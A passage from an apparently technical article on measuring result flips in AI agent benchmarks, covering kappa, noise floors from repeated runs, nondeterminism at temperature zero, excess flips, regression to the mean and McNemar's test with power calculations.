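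If the two rounds were independent, both results would be right with probability A1 × A2 and both wrong with probability (1 − A1) × (1 − A2). For the 360 pairs,

expected agreement = 0.358 × 0.269 + 0.642 × 0.731 = 0.565

kappa = (0.800 − 0.565) / (1 − 0.565) = 0.54

*Better to be in agreement than in bad company* (2022), a comparison of agreement measures, has an equivalent formula that uses the counts directly:

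kappa = 2(RR × WW − RW × WR) / [(RR + WR)(WR + WW) + (RW + WW)(RR + RW)]

This gives 30,414 / 56,334, which is again 0.54. The formula in *The Illusion of Equivalency* has a misprint, with observed instead of expected agreement in the denominator. It would give 1.17 here, although kappa cannot exceed 1.

A kappa of 1 means there were no flips, provided the agent had both successes and failures. A kappa of 0 means the rounds agree as often as independent results with the same accuracies would. This doesn't necessarily mean the agent is fragile. If an agent has the same 90% chance of solving every task, its expected kappa is about 0 even between identical rounds, because chance alone determines which tasks it fails.

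Kappa still depends on accuracy. If the two accuracies differ, some results must have flipped, so kappa cannot reach 1. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) derives a general maximum for an accuracy gap of d. Agreement can be at most 1 − d, and expected agreement is lowest, at (1 − d²) / 2, when the accuracies are equally far above and below 50%. These values give a maximum kappa of (1 − d)² / (1 + d²), or about 0.62 for a gap of 20 points. With the exact accuracies in the example, the maximum is 0.80. Cohen recommended dividing kappa by this maximum when judging the strength of agreement, which gives 0.68 in the example.

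Extreme scores also cause problems for kappa. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) points out that kappa is 0 whenever exactly one side is perfect. It is also 0 when exactly one side fails everything. Gemma 4 E4B has a kappa of 0 even though 21 of its 24 results agree. If an agent fails everything in both rounds, the formula divides zero by zero and kappa is undefined.

Pooling agents can also inflate kappa. Strong configurations tend to succeed in both rounds and weak ones to fail in both, which produces agreement even if each configuration's results are unrelated between rounds. Computing the expected agreement separately for each of the 15 configurations and then averaging raises it from 56.5% to 72.7%, which lowers kappa from 0.54 to 0.27. About half of the apparent consistency therefore came from differences in ability between configurations.

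### Other names for the same rates

Researchers use many names for the loss rate. *SWE-Residual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares coding agents starting from a clean repository with the same agents starting from another agent's failed attempt, and calls the loss rate the "conditional failure rate". *Wavering Oracles* (2026) calls it the "conditional flip rate" and calls the recovery rate the "correct update rate". *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (2026) calls the loss and recovery rates the "adversarial" and "corrective" channels.

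Some papers name the counts instead. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) calls losses "breaks" and gains "fixes", and *FinExam-10K* (2026) groups all four counts under the heading "matched transition metrics".

Rates with similar names can have different denominators. Sheng and Lu define the negative flip rate as a share of the examples that the old model got right. The figures given earlier from Xie and colleagues are shares of all examples, so their 4.17% of negative flips becomes 4.8% under Sheng and Lu's definition. Zhang uses harm and recovery rates for individual models, but his chart comparing prompts shows RW / N and WR / N. It is worth recomputing published rates from the counts before comparing them.

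### Where the flips occurred

The flips in *AGIBenchmark* clustered in a few tasks. Seven losses came from the chair order, six from matching supplier invoices against purchase orders and delivery records, and six from working out the requirements for a parking permit. These three tasks, an eighth of the total, accounted for 19 of the 52 losses and had no gains.

Unlike the rest of the benchmark, the three software tasks had more gains than losses, with seven gains and one loss. This is surprising because their corrections arrived after the agent had begun editing the code, so it had to revise its work. Perhaps the notice made some agents reread the specification, but some of the gains may be luck. Without the software tasks, the benchmark would have 51 losses and 13 gains.

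Flips were also unevenly spread across configurations. Eleven scored lower after the corrections, two scored one task higher and two stayed at zero. Qwen 3.6 35B had 13 of the 72 flips, including a quarter of the gains.

The 360 pairs are not independent, because all 15 configurations faced the same 24 tasks. A correction that is easy to miss can cause a loss in many configurations at once, as the chair order did. The models are also related, with four from the Gemma 4 family and three from Qwen. The pairs therefore provide much less information about how agents handle corrections in general than 360 separate tasks would, so the researchers report the pooled counts as a description of these results and do not run a significance test on them.

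The researchers also don't interpret a single flip as an effect of the correction, because each configuration ran only once per task in each round. In 31 of the 360 second-round runs, the agent never received the correction. They kept those runs because whether the correction arrived depended on what the agent did, so dropping them would have left each configuration with a different, self-selected set of tasks.

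A run can give a different result when it is repeated with the same random seed. Eleven runs were accidentally repeated this way during data collection. In the three pairs that ran on the same machine, both runs produced identical text. In the other eight pairs, the two runs used different versions of the graphics driver, and their text diverged. In five of those eight, either the score changed or the agent received the correction in only one of the two runs.

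## Measuring how many flips occur when nothing changes

The noise floor is the flip rate to expect between two rounds when the evaluator has changed nothing. An evaluator has to repeat runs under the same conditions to measure it. Without that measurement, readers can't tell how many of the flips in *AGIBenchmark* the corrections caused.

### Deriving the noise floor

Suppose an agent has success probability p on a task and its runs are independent, meaning that the result of one run carries no information about the next once p is known. The agent is right and then wrong with probability p(1 − p), and wrong and then right with probability (1 − p)p. The chance of a flip is the sum, 2p(1 − p). It is zero if the agent always solves the task or always fails it, and reaches its maximum of 50% when p is 0.5. Averaging over all tasks gives

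noise floor = mean of 2p(1 − p)

Two agents with the same accuracy can have very different noise floors:

| | Success probabilities on 100 tasks | Accuracy | Noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent C | 50 tasks at 1, 20 at 0.5, 30 at 0 | 60% | 10% |
| Agent D | All 100 tasks at 0.6 | 60% | 48% |

Only 20 of Agent C's tasks can flip, and each flips half the time, for an average of 10 flips. Each of Agent D's tasks flips with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 48%.

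Accuracy therefore only sets an upper limit. If a is the average success probability and V is the variance of p across tasks, the formula becomes

noise floor = 2a(1 − a) − 2V

Agent D has the highest possible noise floor at 60% accuracy because its success probability is the same on every task. The more an agent's tasks split between ones it always solves and ones it always fails, the larger V is and the fewer flips occur.

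Wang (2025) found in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that success probabilities on many benchmarks roughly follow a U-shaped Beta(a, 1 − a) distribution, with many tasks near 0 or 1 and fewer in between. His rule of thumb for the noise floor is therefore a(1 − a), which is half the maximum, or 24% for an agent with 60% accuracy. This estimate is useful for planning, but some agents have noise floors far below it.

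The outcome consistency score of Rabanser and colleagues, the mean of (2p − 1)², equals one minus twice the noise floor, because (2p − 1)² = 1 − 4p(1 − p). Agent C scores 0.80 and Agent D scores 0.04.

### Estimating it from repeated runs

Two identical rounds give an estimate of the noise floor directly, as the share of tasks whose results differ. With more rounds, the evaluator compares every pair of runs on the same task. If the agent solved a task in c of K runs, the share of pairs that disagree is

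2c(K − c) / [K(K − 1)]

For example, if an agent solves a task in four of five runs, 4 of the 10 pairs of runs disagree, or 40%. Averaging this rate over tasks gives an unbiased estimate of the noise floor.

Putting the observed success rate into 2p(1 − p) underestimates the flip rate, because results from a few runs tend to vary less than the true success probability implies. With five runs, the estimate averages four fifths of the true value. Rabanser and colleagues compute consistency this way, so their scores are somewhat too high. The erratic agent described earlier, which always solves 20 tasks and has a 50% chance on 80 others, has a true consistency of 0.2 but would score about 0.36 over five runs. Subtracting twice the pairwise flip rate from one avoids this bias.

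Many researchers report the share of tasks with mixed results, meaning at least one success and one failure. That share is larger than the noise floor and grows with the number of runs. A task with p = 0.5 flips between two runs half the time, but gives mixed results over five runs 94% of the time. Five runs form 10 pairs, and a task with mixed results has either 4 or 6 pairs that disagree, so the noise floor is between 40% and 60% of the share of mixed tasks.

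### How large the noise is

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) is the largest study of repeated agent runs. They tested three models, each in two harnesses, on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Each of these six agents completed ten rounds at its usual settings and ten more with random sampling turned off, for 60,000 runs in all. Accuracy differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of ten rounds at the same settings, and the standard deviation was between 0.7 and 1.8 points.

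Those small movements in accuracy imply many flips. If tasks vary independently, the variance of one round's accuracy is the mean of p(1 − p) divided by the number of tasks, N. The noise floor is therefore 2N times that variance. On 500 tasks, a standard deviation of 1.5 points implies a flip rate of 2 × 500 × 0.015² = 22.5%. About 112 results change, but gains and losses nearly cancel out.

This conversion is rough because ten scores are too few to estimate a variance precisely. In a simulation of 100 coin-toss tasks with five runs each, Wang found that noise estimates based on total scores had about 500 times the variance of estimates based on the results for each task. Evaluators should keep and publish the individual results.

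Bjarnason and colleagues also give figures that narrow the range for two agents. DeepSWE-preview in the R2E-Gym harness solved 52.9% of tasks at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five. This means 37.4% of tasks had mixed results, so the noise floor is between 15% and 22%. Devstral-2 in the nano-agent harness solved 76.2% at least once and 49.1% every time, so its noise floor is between 11% and 16%.

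Noise can be much lower. *CUA-Speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) ran GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort five times on 50 tasks from OSWorld, where agents operate an ordinary desktop computer. The agent solved 42 tasks in all five runs, two tasks in four runs, and six tasks in none. For each of the two tasks with mixed results, 4 of the 10 possible pairs of runs disagree. Averaged over all 50 tasks, this gives a noise floor of 1.6%. Wang's rule of thumb predicts 11% at this agent's accuracy of 87.2%.

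The same agent was less consistent when the computer responded faster. Normally the agent waits two or three seconds for a new screenshot after each action. Aggarwal and colleagues built a mode that returns one within 28 milliseconds, sometimes before the application has reacted. In one task, the agent opened a "Save As" window, received a screenshot without it, and had to request another. In this mode, the agent solved 40 tasks in all five runs, four tasks in four runs, one task in one run, and five tasks in none. The noise floor rose to 4.0%. The increase comes from only three more unstable tasks, so it may be luck, but the "Save As" case shows how timing could add noise.

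Terminal-Bench results are less stable. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) used public leaderboard runs of five agents on the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0, with five runs per task. Depending on the agent, between 27.3% and 42.4% of tasks had some runs that passed and others that failed. The paper excluded runs that failed because of infrastructure problems, so a few tasks have fewer than five runs and the ranges below are approximate.

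| Agent | Benchmark | Tasks with mixed results over five runs | Noise floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (low effort) | OSWorld, 50 tasks | 4% | 1.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra (low effort), fast screenshots | OSWorld, 50 tasks | 10% | 4.0% |
| Devstral-2 in nano-agent | SWE-bench Verified | 27% | 11–16% |
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | SWE-bench Verified | 37% | 15–22% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 27% | 11–16% |
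| GPT-6.1 Sol | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 30% | 12–18% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 36% | 15–22% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 42% | 17–25% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 42% | 17–25% |

An agent that solves more tasks is not necessarily more consistent. Claude Fable 5.1 solved 43 of the 66 tasks in its first run and GPT-5.6 Sol solved only 19, yet each passed some runs and failed others on 28 tasks. The kind of task probably affects consistency too. GPT-6 Astra needed about six batches of actions and 90 seconds for an OSWorld task, which left few opportunities for two runs to diverge.

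*AGIBenchmark* reports a flip rate of 20% between two versions, which is within the range that some agents produce when nothing changes. But chance would not explain why right-to-wrong flips outnumbered wrong-to-right flips by 52 to 20, since two identical rounds should have about as many of each.

Researchers can easily underestimate the noise if they look only at total scores. When *AgentLens* (2026) ran one coding agent five times, the agent's score on a 100-point quality index had a standard deviation of only 0.94, but 16 of the 32 scenarios had mixed results across the runs. *SudoBench* (2026), which tests whether agents stay within their authorisation, ran five models five times each. A single round's score was on average 3.0 points from the five-round mean, and the researchers concluded that single rounds were precise enough for their purpose. But each score covers only 45 pairs of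 scenarios, so an average deviation of 3 points corresponds to a noise floor of roughly 16%, the share of pairs that would flip between two identical runs. The scores may be good enough for comparing averages, but a single flip would be weak evidence of a real change.

### Why temperature zero does not remove the noise

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token, the word or piece of a word it writes next. Results flip even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the token it scores highest and identical inputs should in theory produce identical outputs. *WatchPoint* (2026), a web development benchmark, compares coding agents with and without feedback from a simulated user. The feedback comes only after a failed first attempt, so the first attempts take place under identical conditions. At temperature zero, 113 of 980 first attempts (11.5%) flipped for one model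 and 104 of 820 (12.7%) for another.

One cause is that computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. A model's server processes requests in groups, and the grouping, which depends on how busy the server is, can change that order. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, the small difference can change which one the model picks.

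After that, the two runs have different text to continue from. Bjarnason and colleagues traced this in a task that asked for a new method in Django, a web framework. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature zero were identical for 93 tokens. Then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first guessed which file to edit, inserted the method in the wrong place and broke the code. The second searched the whole directory, examined the code more carefully and solved the task.

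At temperature zero, repeated runs still diverged, but later. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median position of the first differing token moved from 5 to 56, which is still very early in the run. Across the six agents, the standard deviation of accuracy was at least as high at temperature zero as at the usual temperature. Ten rounds are too few to show that the noise increased, but enough to show that it did not disappear.

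Setting the temperature to zero to reduce noise can also change what the evaluator is measuring. DeepSWE-preview's accuracy in nano-agent fell from 31.4% to 20.4% at temperature zero, so the evaluator may end up with results for an agent that nobody would use.

The agent's surroundings vary as well. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable*, tested web agents at temperature zero with a fixed random seed. When they repeated a round of 224 tasks on a classified-ads site with a hosted model, 12.1% to 14.3% of results flipped. They then replayed 133 steps with models running on their own machines, and every step came out exactly the same. Yet in a small test with one of these models, 6% of results flipped because the state of the website, the time and the length of the session differed between runs.

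They found another cause in the labels that a browser assigns to buttons and links. These labels carry no meaning and are reassigned each time the browser captures the page. Shuffling them on an otherwise unchanged page changed which element the agent chose in 12.5% of steps with the hosted model and 20.0% with a smaller one.

Temperature zero prevents flips much better when a task has only one step and no changing environment. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 150 requests that each needed one response with the right tool calls, and repeated the test ten times. The result ever changed on only one request for one model, three for another and four for the third. Noise in agents therefore seems to come largely from small differences that grow over many steps, so an evaluator should measure it on the actual tasks.

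### Excess flips

Once the evaluator knows the noise floor, the next step is to subtract it from the flip rate between versions. Let p be the agent's success probability on a task in the old version and q its success probability in the new one. The chance that one run on each version gives different results is

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p + q − 2pq

The same quantity can be written as

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

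We can check this by expanding the right-hand side. The terms −p² and −q² cancel the p² and q² in (p − q)², which leaves p + q − 2pq.

The first two terms on the right are the noise. Two runs on the old version flip with probability 2p(1 − p), and two runs on the new version with probability 2q(1 − q). Subtracting the average of these, p(1 − p) + q(1 − q), from the flip rate between versions leaves (p − q)². Averaged over tasks, this excess flip rate estimates the mean squared shift in success probability.

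The excess differs between the two agents in the first section that both had counts of 40, 20, 20, 20. The erratic agent flips on 40% of tasks both between versions and within each version, so its excess is zero. The brittle agent also flips on 40% between versions but never within a version, so its excess is 40 percentage points.

Because the shift is squared, a few large shifts count for more than many small ones. An excess of 4% could mean that the agent went from always solving four tasks out of 100 to always failing them, or that its success probability moved by 20 percentage points on every task. If it moved by 10 points on every task, the excess would be only 1%. Squaring also removes the direction of the shift, so the evaluator should report the net change alongside excess flips. The mean squared shift equals the squared net change plus the variance of the shifts across tasks. When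 accuracy stays the same, all the excess comes from gains on some tasks that offset losses on others.

To estimate excess flips, an evaluator runs the agent several times on each version and does the following for every task:

1. Find the share of disagreeing pairs among the runs on the old version, and do the same for the new version.
2. Pair each old run with each new run, and find the share of these pairs that disagree.
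3. Subtract the average of the two shares in step 1 from the share in step 2.

Suppose an agent solves a task in four of five runs on the old version and two of five on the new one. Among the 10 possible pairs of runs within each version, 4 pairs disagree on the old version and 6 on the new one, an average of 50%. Between the versions, 14 of the 25 pairs disagree, or 56%. The excess for this task is therefore 6 percentage points, and the estimate is the average excess over all tasks.

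Squaring the difference between the observed success rates, 80% and 40%, would give 16%. That is too high on average, because chance pushes observed rates apart even when the true probabilities are equal. Adding more tasks doesn't remove this error, because it has the same sign on all of them. Wang derived an equivalent correction for comparing two models. When he used five answers per question on a mathematics benchmark, leaving out the correction produced a typical error of about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

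The estimate for a single task can be negative. If the agent solves the task in three of five runs on both versions, 60% of the pairs of runs within each version have different outcomes, compared with 48% of the pairs between versions, so the excess is −12 percentage points. The evaluator should keep negative estimates, because replacing them with zero would make the average across tasks too high.

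The method needs at least two runs per task on each version, because a version's noise floor is measured by comparing repeated runs, and the two versions can have different noise floors. Suppose an agent always solves every task in the old version and solves each one half the time in the new version. The flip rate between versions is 50%. Subtracting the old version's noise floor, 0%, would leave 50%, while subtracting the new version's, 50%, would leave nothing. Subtracting the average of the two, 25%, leaves the correct value of 25%, which is the square of the 0.5 difference in solve rates.

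Chen, Qian and colleagues also reworded their 150 requests in four harmless ways, and report that rewording caused 11 to 58 times as much variation as rerunning. That ratio is misleading because it compares the spread of individual results under rewording with the spread of 150-item averages under rerunning. The gap is smaller when both are converted to flip rates. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, 2.7% to 4.4% of results flipped between two wordings, while the noise floor was somewhere between 0.5% and 1.5%. For Llama 3.3 70B, 0.3% to 1.7% flipped, and the noise floor was somewhere between 0.4% and 1.1%. These ranges overlap, so rewording may have had little effect on Llama's results.

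### Uncertainty and dependent runs

An estimate of excess flips needs an interval, which the evaluator can get by resampling tasks. A program draws 100 tasks at random from a 100-task benchmark, allowing repeats and keeping all the runs of each drawn task together. It computes the excess flips for that sample, then repeats the draw and calculation a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the values form the interval. If several tasks share a code repository or document, the program should draw them as a group, because the results of similar tasks tend to change together.

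More runs make the estimate more precise. For the erratic agent, whose true excess is zero, two runs per version on the 100 tasks give a margin of about 7.6 percentage points either way. Five runs reduce it to about 2.6 points. Even with five runs, a 10-point shift on every task would be hard to detect because it adds only 1 percentage point of excess flips, although the net change might reveal it.

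These calculations assume independent runs, and dependence can bias the result in either direction. Suppose an agent solves a certain kind of task 80% of the time on days when a server runs well and 20% when it runs badly. An evaluator tests the old version on a good day and the new version on a bad one. Runs from the same day disagree 32% of the time and runs from different days 68% of the time. The excess appears to be 36 percentage points, although the new version had no effect. The best remedy is to run both versions at least twice on each day and compare only runs from the same day. The flip rate is then 32% both within and between versions.

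Conditions can change between repeated runs when the model is hosted by another company. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six combinations of agent and model 52 times each on one machine-learning task, with the prompt, data and machine type fixed. They warn that the host can change its software, load or routing at any time, so the variation they measured includes the effects of any such changes. Websites can also change between runs. In the tests by Wei and colleagues, the effects of earlier runs accumulated on the site, so a later round started from a slightly different state.

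Sediqin and colleagues may have encountered something similar. They ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on 87 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work, and 25.3% of the tasks changed score band (pass, partial or fail) between runs. They later ran 50 of those tasks another five times under the same configuration, and 46.0% changed band. At the earlier rate, about 13 of the 50 tasks would have changed, but 23 did. A gap this large is unlikely if all the runs were independent and conditions stayed the same, so a noise floor measured in one week may not apply to the next.

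Runs can also be too similar. If an evaluator reuses the same random seed on the same machine, two runs may produce identical text, as some accidental repeats did in *AGIBenchmark*. If the evaluator treated those runs as independent, the noise floor would look close to zero, and flips that happen by chance would be counted as excess.

A disturbance that affects many tasks in one round makes the interval too narrow, because resampling treats each task as separate evidence even though one slow server may have caused all the failures. In the OSWorld test with normal screenshots, the scores imply that both of GPT-6 Astra's unstable tasks failed in the first of the five rounds. Two unrelated failures would fall in the same round by chance one time in five. If many failures occur in the same round, the evaluator should look for a shared cause and repeat the comparison on other days.

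### Regression to the mean

Chance also distorts comparisons that start from a selected group of results. Agent C always solves 50 of its 100 tasks, solves another 20 half the time and never solves the other 30, so it gets about 60 right in the first round. Its 40 failures are the 30 tasks it never solves and 10 of the uncertain ones. If the evaluator reruns only those 40, the agent will solve about 5 of the 10 uncertain tasks, an apparent recovery rate of 12.5% even though nothing has changed.

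This is regression to the mean. A group selected for bad results contains some that were bad by chance, and these tend to improve when repeated. Successes tend to get worse for the same reason. Among Agent C's 60 right results, 10 came from uncertain tasks, and about 5 of those will fail in a rerun. Its expected loss rate is therefore 5 out of 60, or 8.3%, even when nothing changes. Over the full set of tasks, the five gains and five losses cancel out, and accuracy stays at 60%. If the evaluator reruns only the failures and adds the new successes to the old ones, accuracy rises to 65% even though the agent has not improved.

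In general, the expected rates between two identical rounds are

loss rate = noise floor / (2a)

recovery rate = noise floor / [2(1 − a)]

Agent D, with its noise floor of 48%, has a loss rate of 40% and a recovery rate of 60% when nothing changes, so a fix that seems to repair 60% of its failures may have had no effect.

Claude Fable 5.1 solved 43 Terminal-Bench tasks in its first run and failed 21 of those at least once in the later runs. Based on the average success rate that Sediqin and colleagues report for those tasks, it would fail about 11 of the 43 in one identical rerun, a loss rate of 26%. The same calculation gives loss rates between 14% and 28% for the five agents. The loss rate of 40.3% in *AGIBenchmark* is higher, but chance could easily account for part of it.

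On Agents' Last Exam, Sediqin and colleagues found that unstable tasks recorded as passes scored lower on average when repeated, while unstable tasks recorded as failures scored higher. They acknowledge that the comparison largely guarantees this pattern, because an unstable pass must have at least one lower result and an unstable failure at least one higher result. The average change over all tasks is more informative, and it was close to zero for every model. The apparent changes came from sorting the tasks by their first result, not from the agents becoming better or worse.

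A second round on the old version provides the right baseline. The evaluator takes the tasks the agent solved in the first round and measures what share of them the agent fails in the second old round and what share it fails in a round on the new version. For Agent C, the share lost in the second old round would be about 8.3%, and the evaluator would attribute only losses beyond that to the new version. The same method works for recoveries, starting from the tasks the agent failed in the first round.

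## Testing whether losses outnumber gains

Repeated runs show how many results flip by chance. An evaluator also has to compare losses with gains to find out whether a new version lowered the agent's overall accuracy. Two identical rounds should produce about as many gains as losses, so a clear surplus of losses is evidence that accuracy really fell. McNemar's test measures how strong that evidence is.

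Suppose an agent attempts the same 89 tasks in both versions, with 9 losses and 3 gains. It solves 6 fewer tasks in the second version, so its accuracy falls by 6.7 percentage points.

### McNemar's test

The test starts from a null hypothesis, the assumption that the agent's true accuracy is the same on both versions. A flip is then as likely to be a gain as a loss, like a fair coin toss. The 77 tasks with the same result in both rounds give no evidence about the direction of the flips, so the test leaves them out. Its exact form has three steps:

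1. Count the flips. Here there are 9 + 3 = 12.
2. Find the chance that 12 tosses of a fair coin give 3 heads or fewer. Of the 4,096 possible sequences, 1 has no heads, 12 have one, 66 have two and 220 have three. That makes 299 sequences, or 7.3%.
3. Double the result, because 3 losses and 9 gains would have been just as surprising. This gives 14.6%.

In symbols, if n is the number of flips and m is the smaller of RW and WR,

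p = 2 × [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)] / 2ⁿ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k flips out of n. If losses and gains are equal, p is set to 1.

This p-value is the chance of an imbalance at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. At p = 0.146, the 6.7-point drop could easily be due to chance.

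The p-value does not measure the size of the drop. It would still be 0.146 if the 12 flips had occurred among 8,900 tasks, where accuracy would have fallen by less than a tenth of a point. An evaluator should therefore report the net change with an interval, which requires its standard error, the typical size of its chance variation:

standard error = √[RW + WR − (RW − WR)² / N] / N

For the 89 tasks, the standard error is √(12 − 36/89) / 89, or 3.8 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed change, from −14.2 to +0.8 points. The results are compatible with both a severe drop and a slight improvement.

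Treating the two accuracies as coming from different sets of tasks would make the interval too wide. In an example from Kübler and colleagues, a model has 50% accuracy and a 10% flip rate, and ignoring the pairing makes the standard error 2.2 times as large as it should be.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to evaluating coding agents, recommends McNemar's test for pass-or-fail results on the same tasks. The test has several forms, which can disagree when there are few flips:

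| Form | Calculation | p for 9 losses and 3 gains |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | As above | 0.146 |
| Mid-p | Exact p minus the chance of exactly this split, C(12, 3) / 2¹² | 0.092 |
| Chi-square | (RW − WR)² / (RW + WR) = 3.0, compared with a chi-square distribution | 0.083 |
| Chi-square with continuity correction | (\|RW − WR\| − 1)² / (RW + WR) = 2.1, compared with the same distribution | 0.149 |

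*The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compared these forms in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs and no true difference. At the 5% level, a test should raise a false alarm at most 5% of the time. The exact form averaged only 2.0%, but being this strict also makes it miss more real changes. The mid-p form averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%. The plain chi-square form exceeded 5% in 29% of the scenarios, though never by more than 0.4 percentage points. Fagerland and colleagues recommend the mid-p form and advise against both the exact form and the continuity correction.

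The choice of form matters less on large benchmarks. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, simulated tests with 500 tasks and found that the exact form typically detected a change 76% of the time, compared with 79% for the mid-p form. The evaluator should pick a form before seeing the results, since choosing the smallest of four p-values afterwards raises the false-alarm rate.

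The same goes for the choice between a one-sided and a two-sided test. A one-sided test skips the doubling in step 3 and checks only whether the agent got worse. Here it gives p = 0.073. Kübler and colleagues use it for compressed models because they only want to detect deterioration. Rewording or repairing a benchmark can also make its tasks easier, so a two-sided test is the better default for comparing versions.

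### The smallest change a test can detect

The power of a test is the chance that it detects a real change of a given size. Researchers often aim for 80% power at the 5% significance level, and the standard error determines how large a change must be to reach that power.

Each task adds −1, 0 or +1 to the difference between gains and losses. The average of the squares of these numbers is the flip rate, so when gains and losses are about equal, the standard error of the net change is √(flip rate / N). For a significant result, the observed change must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. Observed changes vary around the true one, and 80% of the time they fall short of it by no more than 0.84 standard errors. The true change must therefore be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors:

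smallest detectable change ≈ 2.8 × √(flip rate / N)

With 12 flips in 89 tasks, the smallest drop the test would detect 80% of the time is 2.8 × √(0.135 / 89), or 11 percentage points. It would detect a true drop of 6.7 points only about 40% of the time.

| Tasks | Flip rate 10% | Flip rate 20% | Flip rate 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.9 points | 12.5 points | 17.7 points |
| 500 | 4.0 points | 5.6 points | 7.9 points |
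| 2,000 | 2.0 points | 2.8 points | 4.0 points |

A drop of a given size is harder to detect when more results flip, because the extra losses and gains mostly add noise without changing the difference between them. Detecting the same drop therefore takes more tasks for an erratic agent than for a consistent one.

Kübler and colleagues suggest saving money by removing tasks that are unlikely to flip. They ran a model ten times on MMLU-Pro, a set of 12,032 exam questions, and dropped the questions whose result never changed. This removed almost half the questions but kept 86% to 89% of the flips that two kinds of compression caused. The saving is attractive for agents because their runs are expensive. But users rely most on the tasks an agent always solves on the old version, and removing those tasks from a robustness test would hide any that the new version breaks.

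Kotawala's resolution ratio expresses how far a benchmark is from being large enough. It is

q = N / N*

where N* is the number of tasks needed to detect a change as large as the observed one with 80% power at the 5% level. In the notation used here,

N* = 2.8² × (flip rate − net change²) / net change²

For 9 losses and 3 gains, N* is about 225, so q = 89 / 225, or 0.40. Kotawala calls a difference resolvable if q is at least 1. This is stricter than statistical significance, since a result with p = 0.05 has a q of only (1.96 / 2.80)², or 0.49. For example, two models differed by 0.46 points on the 10,042 questions of HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. The chi-square form of the test gave p = 0.049, the exact form gave p = 0.054, and q was about 0.5.

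For a single comparison, as Kotawala acknowledges, q contains no information that the p-value lacks, and a low q doesn't show that two models are equal. q is mainly useful for planning, and even then the estimate is rough because the observed change is uncertain. About 50 tasks would be enough if the true drop were 14 points, at the bottom of the interval, but the evaluator would need thousands if it were 1 point. It is better to decide in advance what size of drop would matter and calculate the number of tasks from that.

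Many published rankings rest on differences too small for their benchmarks to resolve. Kotawala made 40 comparisons between models on the Open LLM Leaderboard and found 11 unresolved, including all seven with a gap of 2 points or less. Every gap above 5 points was resolved. Agent benchmarks often have only about a hundred tasks, so the smallest gap they can resolve is much larger.

Power calculators can also underestimate the number of tasks needed. Kotawala calculated that distinguishing 65% from 60% accuracy takes 1,028 tasks when the correlation between the two sets of results is 0.3. Applying the standard correction for pairing to the output of three of five common formulas and calculators gives 515, because those three use the variance of one system instead of the variance of the difference between two systems.

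### A math agent on 40 problems

Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025), in *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, ran a small test of this kind on Intel's DeepMath agent, which can write and run Python code. The agent attempted 40 problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, and five variants of each. Four variants only renamed the variables and other symbols. The fifth kept the method of proof but changed the setting and the answer, so it was not strictly comparable.

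The agent solved 11 of the original problems, or 27.5%. The reported accuracies and p-values imply these losses and gains:

| Variant | Accuracy | Losses | Gains | Exact p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive names | 17.5% | 4 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Unrelated nouns as names | 15.0% | 5 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| Misleading names | 22.5% | 3 | 1 | 0.625 |
| Garbled strings as names | 15.0% | 5 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| New setting and answer | 20.0% | 5 | 2 | 0.453 |

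None of the differences was significant, but the test had little power to detect one. Five flips in the same direction give p = 2 / 2⁵, or 0.0625, so the exact test requires at least six flips to reach significance. With garbled names, the agent lost 5 of the 11 problems it had solved and gained none, a result that was not significant. The mid-p form would give 0.031 for the two variants with five losses and no gains, but these results would not be significant after correcting for five comparisons.

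Accuracy fell on all five variants, but this is weaker evidence than five independent comparisons would be, because each drop was measured against the same single round on the original problems. If the agent was lucky in that round, every drop would look larger than it really was. Hao and colleagues call the agent test exploratory and do not extend their claims about models to agents.

Using more problems makes smaller drops detectable. Hao and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4 as a plain model on all 1,051 Putnam problems. It solved 26.5% of the originals, about the same share as the agent, and 5.1 points fewer when the names were garbled. That drop was significant, although it was less than half the agent's 12.5-point drop.

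### Why a non-significant result does not establish robustness

A non-significant result can mean that the version had no effect or that the test was too small to detect one. Researchers often fail to distinguish the two. *GameEngineBench* (2026), which tests coding agents on 110 tasks in a networked game engine, makes 55 comparisons between agents and labels the 28 non-significant ones "ties". In one tie, Claude Fable 5 solved 21 tasks that GPT-5.5 failed, and GPT-5.5 solved 8 that Claude Fable 5 failed. The p-value was 0.024 before correction for multiple comparisons and 0.482 after.

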